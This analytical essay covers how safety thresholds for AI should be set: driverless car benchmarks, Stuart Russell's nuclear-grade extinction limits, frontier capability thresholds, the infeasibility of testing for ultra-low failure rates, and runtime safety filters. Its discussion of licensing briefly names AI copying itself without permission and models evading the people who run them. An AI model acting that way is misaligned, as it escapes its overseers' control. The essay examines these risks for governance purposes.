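The 56.5% is about five times the share of Americans who would accept a car that was 10% safer, even though a careful driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one. National attitudes may differ, but the wording probably matters too. On a slider that runs to 100%, 10% looks low, while "slightly safer" sounds good enough. I would not be surprised if a third wording produced another large shift, so a regulator could hardly treat "five times as safe" as the public's settled view.

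Americans have not become more accepting of driverless cars as the cars have become more common. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who think roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). The AAA Foundation (2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis.

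Most of these questions are about riding in a self-driving car, not whether such cars should be on the road. A careful driver may refuse to use one but still prefer that a drunk neighbour did. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. This weakens the objection that bystanders have not consented to these cars, since some of the people most exposed to bad driving seem to welcome them.

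### Drug trials and unequal harms

Schneier also quotes a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who compares road testing to a cancer drug trial, in which the company cannot excuse deaths by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. Several readers replied beneath Schneier's post that this misunderstands trials, since patients often die during them and the drug is judged by whether more die with it than without it.

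The readers are right about how to count the deaths, but trials protect patients in other ways. Patients consent, researchers usually assign them to treatments at random, and an independent committee can stop the trial. A pedestrian near a test car has none of these protections. The comparison is therefore a good argument for independent monitoring and for agreeing in advance when to stop, but a weak one for demanding near-perfection.

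Another objection is that machines make mistakes of their own. Removing the driver may not prevent all the crashes attributed to human error, which RAND puts at more than 90% of the total. Shariff and colleagues point out that investigators often infer human error merely because they find no obvious fault in the car or the road. The figure also doesn't account for new kinds of crash. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes the law professor Matthew Wansley, who warns that autonomous vehicles "will make errors that human drivers would not make".

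An AI's errors may hurt different people than a human operator's errors do. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars would kill 50 and 40. Total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths would double. Someone who cares only about the total would accept this. Others could require AI to be safer than humans for each group separately, which is a much stricter test.

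An average can hide dangerous conditions in the same way. If human drivers have 90 crashes on dry roads and 10 in snow, and driverless cars making the same trips have 45 and 30, the cars are 25% safer overall but three times as dangerous in snow. The remedy here is simpler, because regulators can limit the cars' operational design domain to dry roads, where they have half as many crashes as human drivers. Any fair comparison, including one based on Waymo's crash figures, has to use human crash rates from similar roads and weather.

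Yearly averages also hide the risk of common-cause failures, in which one fault affects many machines at once. A faulty software update could make thousands of cars repeat the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers usually make mistakes independently.

### Which human drivers?

Average crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Goodall describes a machine that only matches the average as "somewhere between drunk and sober" and thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce one.

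He estimated how much less often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver would crash, using an American study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over some 30 million miles. Such "model" driving accounted for about 18.7% of the sampled driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. That implies about 1,347 crashes per 100 million miles for model drivers, a third fewer than the 2,020 for all drivers.

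Distracted driving accounted for nearly all the difference. Excluding drunk driving lowered the rate only to 2,010, but excluding distracted driving lowered it to 1,350. These figures include minor bumps that caused no damage, and alcohol probably plays a larger part in fatal crashes.

A car that was 10% safer than average would have about 1,818 crashes over the same distance, or 35% more than a model driver. It could reduce deaths across the country while increasing the risk to an attentive driver who switched to it. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the car should be compared with the drivers it actually replaces, including drunk ones. A regulator deciding what to license may reasonably ask for more, since it would not knowingly license a distracted human. Britain has chosen the stricter benchmark, requiring authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent"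 human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

### Systems that no person could replace

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because they think it measures how well a system does its job rather than the harm it causes. They add that AI fails unpredictably and in ways humans don't, so engineers should assess it like any other safety-critical technology, even when it takes over a person's work.

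This is a good reason not to substitute a favourable average for a hazard analysis, but a less convincing reason to ignore the human record. An accident rate measures harm, and a regulator who keeps a safer machine off the road accepts the deaths that human drivers cause in the meantime. Regulators could require both a hazard analysis and a better record than human drivers.

For some systems, though, there is no human safety record to compare with. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when readings such as pressure or temperature cross a set limit, and no operator could watch every reading and respond as quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West note that the early literature on technological risk, including Starr's, did not compare machines with human error, because the systems it covered did work that people could not have done.

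Suppose an operator doing this job by hand would fail once in 100 emergencies, the existing electronics fail once in 10,000, and a new learned component fails once in 1,000. The component is ten times safer than the person, but it would replace equipment that is ten times safer still. In this case, the component has to be compared with the existing equipment or with a numerical limit on risk, not with a human.

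The same problem can arise within a single workplace. A mine that replaces its truck drivers can compare accident rates before and after. But it may also need a new system that stops every truck when someone walks into the driverless area. No driver did that job, so engineers have to base the system's acceptable failure rate on the harm a failure would cause.

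## The case for holding general-purpose AI to nuclear-grade risk limits

Some AI researchers want regulators to judge general-purpose AI, too, by the harm a failure would cause. They argue that the strictest standard should apply to whatever could do the most harm, which may be a very capable general-purpose model rather than a truck or a reactor. They agree with Shladover and Cummings on the principle but disagree with them about which machines are the most dangerous.

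Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, is the best-known advocate of this view. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human abilities and may then exceed them. He doubts that chatbots based on language models will reach that level, so his argument is mostly about systems that companies are trying to build and only partly about the ones they already sell.

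### Russell's arithmetic

In Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell says that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. Whitworth lists much higher figures from the heads of AI companies, including 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

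Simply dividing the executives' figures by the limits gives a bigger gap than that. Their lowest figure, 10%, is 10 million times the looser limit, and 25% is 250 million times the stricter one. But the executives' figures cover no stated period, while the meltdown limit is a chance per year, and the extinction limit must be one too for the comparison to work. The table therefore spreads Amodei's 25% over various periods, assuming the same chance every year.

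| Period covered by the 25% | Chance per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 25 million | 250 million |
| 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 25 years | 1.1% | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

Spreading the risk over 10 years shrinks the gap by a factor of about 9, and over 25 years by about 22. Russell's own multiple corresponds to a 0.1% chance per year, at which it would take about 105 years to reach 10% and almost 290 to reach 25%. He gave a different multiple in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*. He cited engineers at AI companies who put the risk at 60% or 70%, and said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

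If the executives are even roughly right, the industry still exceeds the looser limit. A 25% risk would have to be spread over nearly 29 million years to meet it. Even if that figure is a thousand times too high and the true chance is 0.025% over 25 years, the annual risk is 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times the looser limit. The number of years chosen therefore has little effect on the conclusion, which depends almost entirely on whether the estimates mean anything.

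Some of these estimates do not measure extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave a figure that suits Russell's purpose better because it specifies both the outcome and the period. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. That works out at a little over 1% per year, about a million times the looser limit.

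A limit of 1 in 10 million is strict even for reactors, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage. If extinction only had to be 10 to 100 times rarer than that, a 25% chance of it over 25 years would exceed the limit by a factor of about 1,100 to 11,000, which is a far smaller gap than Russell's but still not reassuring.

Nuclear limits also apply to each plant separately. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors just met a limit of 1 in 10 million per year, there would be a meltdown somewhere about once in 25,000 years. An extinction limit has to cover the whole AI industry, because humanity couldn't recover from even one failure. With 20 equally risky models in use, each could add a risk of no more than 1 in 2 billion per year to stay within the looser limit.

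### Licences before release

Russell wants governments to decide what developers must demonstrate before releasing a model. Amodei has called for slower progress, which Russell compares to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell asks for "a barrier across the track" that opens only for systems with the necessary safety properties. Aircraft makers and drug companies already face such a barrier. He thinks Amodei's proposals amount to the same thing.

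Russell does not expect companies to build the barrier themselves. According to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026), he believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing, but that any who stopped alone would fall behind competitors and then be removed by their investors. One of them told him privately that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

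By mid-2026 the American government had taken small steps toward stricter oversight of AI. Russell told the historian Nils Gilman that the White House was discussing a system with AI companies similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* also describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, because of the cyberattack abilities the model had shown in testing, and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Under a licensing system, the dispute over those abilities would have taken place before anyone outside the company could use the model.

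Deciding what a licence should require is harder. Khlaaf's objection that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle applies here, and Russell accepts much of it. A requirement for an aeroplane can be specific, such as that it should not touch the ground unless the pilot intends it to, but a general-purpose model has countless uses and nearly as many ways to do harm. He therefore suggests starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Inspectors can at least test for these, although passing the test does not establish a failure rate.

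### A limit for each type of consequence

In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", of which extinction is only one. Under this approach, which safety integrity levels already use, a model that might help someone start a pandemic would face a much stricter limit than one that might leak customers' data.

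His own figures illustrate what such a scale might look like. He told Gilman that Chernobyl killed around 4,000 people and COVID 20 million. Suppose regulators allow a 4,000-death accident a 1 in 10 million chance per year and tighten the limit in proportion to the number of deaths. A disaster as deadly as COVID would then have to be rarer than 1 in 50 billion per year, and the extinction of 8 billion people rarer than 1 in 20 trillion. Russell's extinction limit is thousands of times looser, so critics who find it absurdly strict are not comparing it with how safety engineers often treat large accidents. But nobody designed the proportional rule for a loss this large, and no analyst could show that anything meets a limit of 1 in 20 trillion.

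Existing limits vary widely between countries and industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Borrowing a nuclear or industrial standard for AI therefore means making a political choice among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, it could forbid a model from raising the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold sets what a model must not be able to do unless its developer adds protection. Risk thresholds are better grounded in what people care about, but they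 are harder to evaluate reliably, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use them mainly to set capability thresholds and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

An invented example shows how a risk limit could lead to a capability threshold. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so an attack succeeds about once in 10,000 years. Suppose also that society allows AI to add at most another 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance. A model would then cross the capability threshold if it more than doubled each person's chance of success. Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing how people with and without the model perform on harmless stand-in tasks.

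The result is only as reliable as its assumptions. If 1,000 people try each year instead of 100, the same risk threshold lets the model improve each person's chance by only 10%. Nobody has a good estimate of the number of would-be attackers, and a developer that assumed 100 could release a model whose risk is several times the limit. For reasons like this, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions about a model but not determine them.

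They also discuss who should decide whether a model is deployed. A regulator might have to approve it first, or might only hold a veto. Developers could support an application with a safety case, which would have to connect the tests, safeguards and remaining risk to a limit that someone else had set.

### What developers use instead of probabilities

AI developers have adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk thresholds that would justify them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the approach that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share. Each company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and tightens security and release conditions when a model reaches a threshold. Lawmakers have used an even cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

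| Who sets the line | What it applies to | Where the line is |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulator | Risk of death, per plant-year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| OpenAI | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm | A "meaningful increase" in the risk, with no figure |
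| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | Presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |

The first two lines limit how often something bad may happen. The OpenAI line triggers further precautions but doesn't specify how much risk may remain after the company takes them. The EU figure is easy to check but is the weakest indicator of danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different abilities and safeguards.

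OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company partial credit for this definition but only 16% overall for setting a risk tolerance, because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to the definition or specify how many thousands it means. An airline regulator could not decide which aircraft to ground if its only standard were that a "meaningful increase" in crashes was unacceptable.

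Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers use a variety of baselines, whereas mature safety-critical industries generally measure systems against criteria fixed in advance. A moving baseline is particularly risky because the increases compound. If each new model is allowed to add 5% to the risk from models already on the market, the total can double after about 15 releases, even though every model passed.

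Developers can fairly answer that no one has given them a usable number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a 2025 white paper by Schuett, Choi and colleagues with the OECD, found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes complete risk models as "extremely difficult to develop" and recommends starting with a small set of scenarios. It also calls for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

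Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, say that company thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or verify that a model has crossed one. They derive common thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons from the expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, however, they rely instead on the observed rate of progress. Self-improving AI is central to many fears of losing control, so the expected-harm method fails close to where Russell most needs it.

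### Calculated risks and personal estimates

The main objection to Russell's comparison is that its two risk figures are produced by different methods. Engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual components. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency pumps fail once in 100 demands, and a separate backup also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, the core melts by this route once in 10 million reactor-years. Analysts repeat this calculation for many other routes and add up the results. Anyone who distrusts the total can check the pipe records, test the pumps or look for a route that the analysts missed.

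An executive's 25% estimate isn't built from parts that others can check. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that few people question where such estimates come from, and regards the story of AI destroying humanity as one that the industry has imposed. Axios more charitably explains that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. But if 10% only expresses uncertainty, dividing it by a limit of 1 in 100 million doesn't reliably show how far the risk exceeds that limit. The people who give estimates also disagree widely. In New Delhi, Russell quoted engineers who put the risk at 60% or 70%, but Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

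Because of this objection, multiples such as "a million times too dangerous" cannot be treated as measurements. The objection is weaker against the demand for strict limits, partly because nuclear risk figures are not measurements either. No one has observed a reactor for 10 million years, so the figures are calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of its backups. That method fails when one event disables several backups together, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011. Starr left such a wide gap between his target and his upper bound because he expected calculations like these to be wrong.

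Russell's supporters can also argue that the missing calculation counts against the developers. If an aircraft maker could not estimate how often the wings would come off, a regulator would not treat that as a reason to let the aircraft fly. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD organised a meeting of AI, nuclear and aviation experts where this question came up. Their account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, records that some participants had doubts because frontier AI keeps changing, has many uses and has little history of accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

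The history supports them. American regulators licensed reactors, under strict rules, for years before anyone could calculate the chance of a severe accident.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar argument for research in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he does not know how worried he ought to be, and that with stakes this high he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. But uncertainty justifies funding research much more easily than withholding a useful technology, because research is cheap and withholding the technology may mean losing substantial benefits.

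A case for caution also needs some account of how the harm would happen, or it would rule out anything that someone could imagine causing a disaster. The early reactor regulators knew that fuel melts when it loses cooling. Some of Russell's scenarios are nearly as concrete, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a national grid and cuts off hospitals. But his suggestion to Whitworth that a superintelligent system might "suck all the heat out of the atmosphere" doesn't describe a mechanism that an engineer could guard against. There is a good case for making developers prove safety against the grid attack, and it extends to loss of control to the extent that tests can show models evading the people who run them.

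A regulator that applied the limit of 1 in 100 million would have to refuse every frontier model today, because no developer could show that its model meets it. Russell accepts that outcome for superintelligence, and in October 2025 he signed a call to ban its development until it can be done safely. His proposal to set separate limits for different consequences is more workable for existing models, because a regulator could demand strong evidence about biological weapons or attacks on power grids without first determining the probability of extinction.

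## Can very low failure rates be shown for a system that learned its behaviour?

A regulator can enforce a limit on risk only if someone can show that a machine meets it. With a car or a robot, the obvious method is to run it for a long time and count the failures. This works for modest limits, but the strictest ones require more testing than anyone could do.

### How much testing a low rate requires

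Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures in different hours are independent. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). If it does so, engineers can reject, at 95% confidence, every failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λn = 2.996. So after n failure-free hours, engineers can conclude only that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

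To support the American aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours by testing alone, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Ten thousand copies running in parallel could finish the original test in 34 years, provided they all kept the same software and met realistic conditions.

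For this reason, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of such software. They considered targets between one failure in 10 million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

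Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They thought the requirements for the most critical software were often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle was more often demonstrating such reliability than achieving it. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

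Regulators have approved safety-critical systems without being able to verify them fully. *Design for Validation* describes the Airbus A320 as the start of civil aviation's dependence on flight-critical digital electronics. The British authority certified the aircraft, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software.

Low failure rates are much easier to show by testing when a safety function acts only on demand. Thirty successful demands in a row support a claim that the function fails on at most 10% of demands, the highest rate SIL 1 allows. The equivalent numbers are 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A test rig that triggered an emergency shutdown every ten minutes could complete 3,000 demands in three weeks, though the demands would have to resemble real emergencies.

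Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of software reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest", but modest levels are still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks they should do so where they can, because they may miss chances to reduce the risk if they merely follow a standard.

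### Test mileages for driverless cars

Fatal crashes happen far more often than once in a billion hours, but they are still rare enough to make testing slow. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Kalra and Paddock wrote that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

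The range is wide because the distance a fleet must drive depends on the safety claim being tested. Shladover's figure for human drivers is one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours. If a fleet drove three times as long, 10.8 million hours, without a fatal crash, that would support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, 10.8 million hours is 324 million miles.

But even cars that are safer than human drivers would often fail this test. Cars twice as safe would pass only 22% of the time, and cars exactly as safe only 5%. A fairer test would allow some fatal crashes and compare their rate with that of human drivers. The table shows how much driving it would take to establish that the cars are safer than human drivers by any margin, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. The fleet in the last column has 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day.

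| True advantage over human drivers | Driving needed | Distance at 30 mph | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer fatal crashes | 72 million hours | 2.2 billion miles | 20 years |
| 20% fewer | 520 million hours | 16 billion miles | 140 years |
| 10% fewer | 2.15 billion hours | 64 billion miles | 590 years |
| 5% fewer | 8.8 billion hours | 263 billion miles | 2,400 years |

Halving the safety advantage to be demonstrated roughly quadruples the driving required. RAND's most permissive policy would allow cars on sale once they are 10% safer than human drivers, but a fleet of this size could not demonstrate that margin from data on deaths in five centuries. Larger fleets would take less time, and some have grown a good deal since 2016.

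Injury crashes are about 59 times as common as fatal ones in Shladover's figures, so the same fleet could show a 10% advantage in injuries within about ten years. That would be evidence about deaths only if driverless cars had roughly the same ratio of fatal to injury crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided most minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed would look much safer than it was if judged by injuries.

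### Updates and starting assumptions

All these calculations assume that the machine stays the same. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that the 3/n rule needs independent trials and that a statistical guarantee applies only to the configuration engineers tested. Strictly, a car's earlier record therefore doesn't count after an update.

If the fleet of 1,000 cars received new software every month, each version would drive only about 304,000 hours. With no failures, that would support a failure rate of about one in 101,000 hours. This is enough to compare injury crashes with the human rate of one in 61,000 hours, but it is 36 times too weak for fatal crashes. Developers want to count the previous version's record towards the new one. If they correct one rule in ordinary software, they may be able to show that nothing else changed, but this is much harder after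 they retrain a learned component.

Bayesian methods combine test results with other evidence. Engineers start with a degree of confidence in the machine and revise it as its record grows. The record alone justifies only limited confidence. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, a machine that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

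Conservative Bayesian methods let engineers state a limited belief and assume the worst about everything it leaves open. Suppose the target is one failure in a billion hours, and the system's design gives the engineers some confidence that the true rate is at least ten times lower. The method assumes that the rate is exactly ten times lower if they are right, and that the system only just misses the target if they are wrong. These two cases are so close that running without failures is weak evidence for one over the other. Each billion hours without a failure multiplies the odds that the engineers are right by only about 2.5.

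| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Years of running |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion | 373,000 |
| 80% | 1.7 billion | 197,000 |
| 90% | 830 million | 95,000 |
| 95% | none | none |

If the engineers start out 90% confident, they need less than a third of the testing that the 3/n rule requires, but that is still 95,000 years. At 95%, they have reached the goal before the first test. The calculation prevents them from adding hidden optimism later, but they still need a good reason for their initial confidence, and for targets this strict, nearly all the assurance has to come from that reason.

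With conventional software, a rigorous design process gives engineers a strong initial belief that the system is safe, and testing then confirms or refutes it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument by the safety engineer Philip Koopman that machine learning undermines this. A developer who trains a model on data skips much of the design process, and so has less reason to begin with 90% confidence that the system is safe.

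### Why the usual methods strain on learned components

Engineers normally check a program against a specification, which states what it should do for each kind of input. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power rely on such specifications, on known ways of failing and on components that respond to the same input in the same way. But developers of large AI models train a model first and then discover what it can do. Even for a much narrower task, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a pedestrian, which is generally why developers use machine learning for it.

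Nolte and colleagues add that a model with up to trillions of interacting numbers is too complex for engineers to inspect part by part, and that a slight change in its input can greatly change its output. A test with one photograph of a cyclist is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the model will handle a nearly identical one.

However, they attribute much of the difficulty to the open world rather than to AI. Developers cannot foresee every situation, so a car that ran entirely on handwritten rules would face the same problem. This seems right, and it affects the choice of remedy. Restricting a car to mapped streets and good weather reduces surprises whatever software it runs, but does not explain why a model misreads a familiar scene.

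Looking through the test record for faults works well when a few common ones cause most of the failures, but badly when thousands of rare ones do. For example, a car might be unable to handle 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which comes up once in 10 million hours. Together they would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. In a million hours of testing, the developers would meet about 95 of these kinds. Even if they fixed all 95 perfectly, the car would still fail about once in 11,000 hours, because more than 900 kinds would remain.

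A good record can also be misleading if conditions change. Suppose a haul truck's vision model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours of rain and once in a million hours of dry weather. At a mine where it rains 1% of the time, the truck would fail about once in 500,000 hours. At a mine where it rains 30% of the time, the same software would fail about once in 33,000 hours.

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, instead of testing a sample of inputs. They might prove that a controller never commands more than a certain speed, or that small changes in the brightness of an image do not alter a model's answer. Tan distinguishes two conditions that such a proof depends on. The checking program must be sound, meaning that it approves only what satisfies the formal statement, and the formal statement must capture what people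 need. For example, proving that small changes in brightness do not alter a model's answer does not help if the model already mistakes a worker for a bush.

Tan's own demonstration used AI to help with engineering design, not to control a machine. The AI wrote a program that generated the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Stress calculations for the part also gave favourable results, but these did not pass because there was too little evidence that they would hold up under a finer calculation, so the decision went to an engineer. The automatic checks could settle questions about geometry, which can be stated exactly, but not whether the stress results were trustworthy.

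### Building an argument for a learned component

Because testing and proof both fall short, researchers have developed ways to assemble several kinds of evidence into a safety case. In AMLAS, a method from the University of York, developers produce an argument at each stage of a machine learning component's life. The original version applies to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with correct answers.

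*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score for its actions. Such programs are harder to assess than vision models, which an assessor can check picture by picture. Whether it is safe for a robot to turn left usually depends on what it does next, so the assessor has to judge whole sequences of actions.

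| Stage | What the developers produce |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component |
| Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can build to |
| Data management | Data requirements with reasons, and plans for training, internal tests and verification |
| Model learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results |
| Verification | Results and a log of the verification work |
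| Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

An independent team writes the verification plan. If the model fails verification, the developers go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect different data. Training usually takes place in a simulator, because letting a physical robot learn by crashing is expensive and dangerous. The developers therefore need evidence that the simulator reproduces real movement accurately and covers the conditions in which the robot will work.

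Imrie and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle. On at least 60% of missions, it must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and have at most a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle. They point out that the last two requirements conflict with reaching the goal, since a vehicle scored only on arriving would cut through an unsafe zone whenever that was quicker. Developers who notice this early can penalise such shortcuts during training.

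These are very lenient limits. Thirty missions without a collision would support a limit of a 10% chance of collision per mission, but a limit of one in a million would take 3 million missions. AMLAS-RL can reveal a missing requirement or an unrealistic simulator, both fairly common reasons for a system to fail, but it does not reduce the number of missions needed to show that failures are very rare.

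Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for safety cases. One template covers updates and ties the safety claims to measurements that continue after deployment, which suits learned components better than a document that engineers write once and file away. Another covers tasks with no certain right answer by comparing the AI with the people or system it replaces. However, their case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders, so it provides little evidence that the templates would satisfy someone approving an AI-controlled crane.

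The car industry has its own specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. Nolte and colleagues complain that it assumes engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle, and gives no specific method for connecting that analysis to the model's performance. The connection is not obvious, because a detector that finds pedestrians in 99% of images may miss each person in one image in a hundred, which hardly matters, or may miss one person in a hundred completely. Since engineers cannot foresee everything, Nolte and colleagues also want developers to keep checking their assumptions once the cars are in use, and in severe cases to take the whole fleet off the road until they have fixed the problem.

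### Putting a simple safety function around the learned part

*Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on anything engineers cannot accurately determine. A learned component's failure rate is one such quantity. Engineers can let the component do the difficult work but have something simpler that can overrule it. Tan describes this approach, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call for when engineers can get only weak assurance about a component. Either a guard backed by much stronger evidence checks the component's behaviour while it runs, or a different kind of backup can take over.

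Factories have good reasons to want this arrangement. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), most production robots follow fixed programs and cannot adjust when materials vary. Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, designed a safety architecture for the Japanese company Hitachi that would let industrial robots use AI-based controllers.

The simplest guard stops the machine whenever it detects danger, but a machine that keeps stopping for no good reason is of little use in a factory or on a railway. Mynavi News reports that in September 2026 Hitachi announced a filter meant to avoid this. It works as follows:

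1. During design, engineers organise the system's specifications into a map of how its parts and functions relate, and use this to identify hazards and safety constraints. They express the constraints as conditions on things like stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles.
2. While the machine runs, the AI proposes a command and the filter checks in real time whether it meets the conditions.
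3. The filter lets an acceptable command through. It corrects an unacceptable one only as far as necessary, to preserve as much as possible of what the AI was trying to do.
4. If no correction is enough, a safety device that is separate from the AI stops the machine.

The check in the second step uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the machine is from breaking a constraint. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. Suppose a slow cart must stay at least 1 metre from a person standing in its path. Its margin is the distance minus 1 metre, and the rule is that the margin may shrink each second by no more than half its present size. If the AI keeps asking for 1.5 metres per second, the filter responds like this:

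| Distance to the person | Fastest speed allowed | Speed the cart gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

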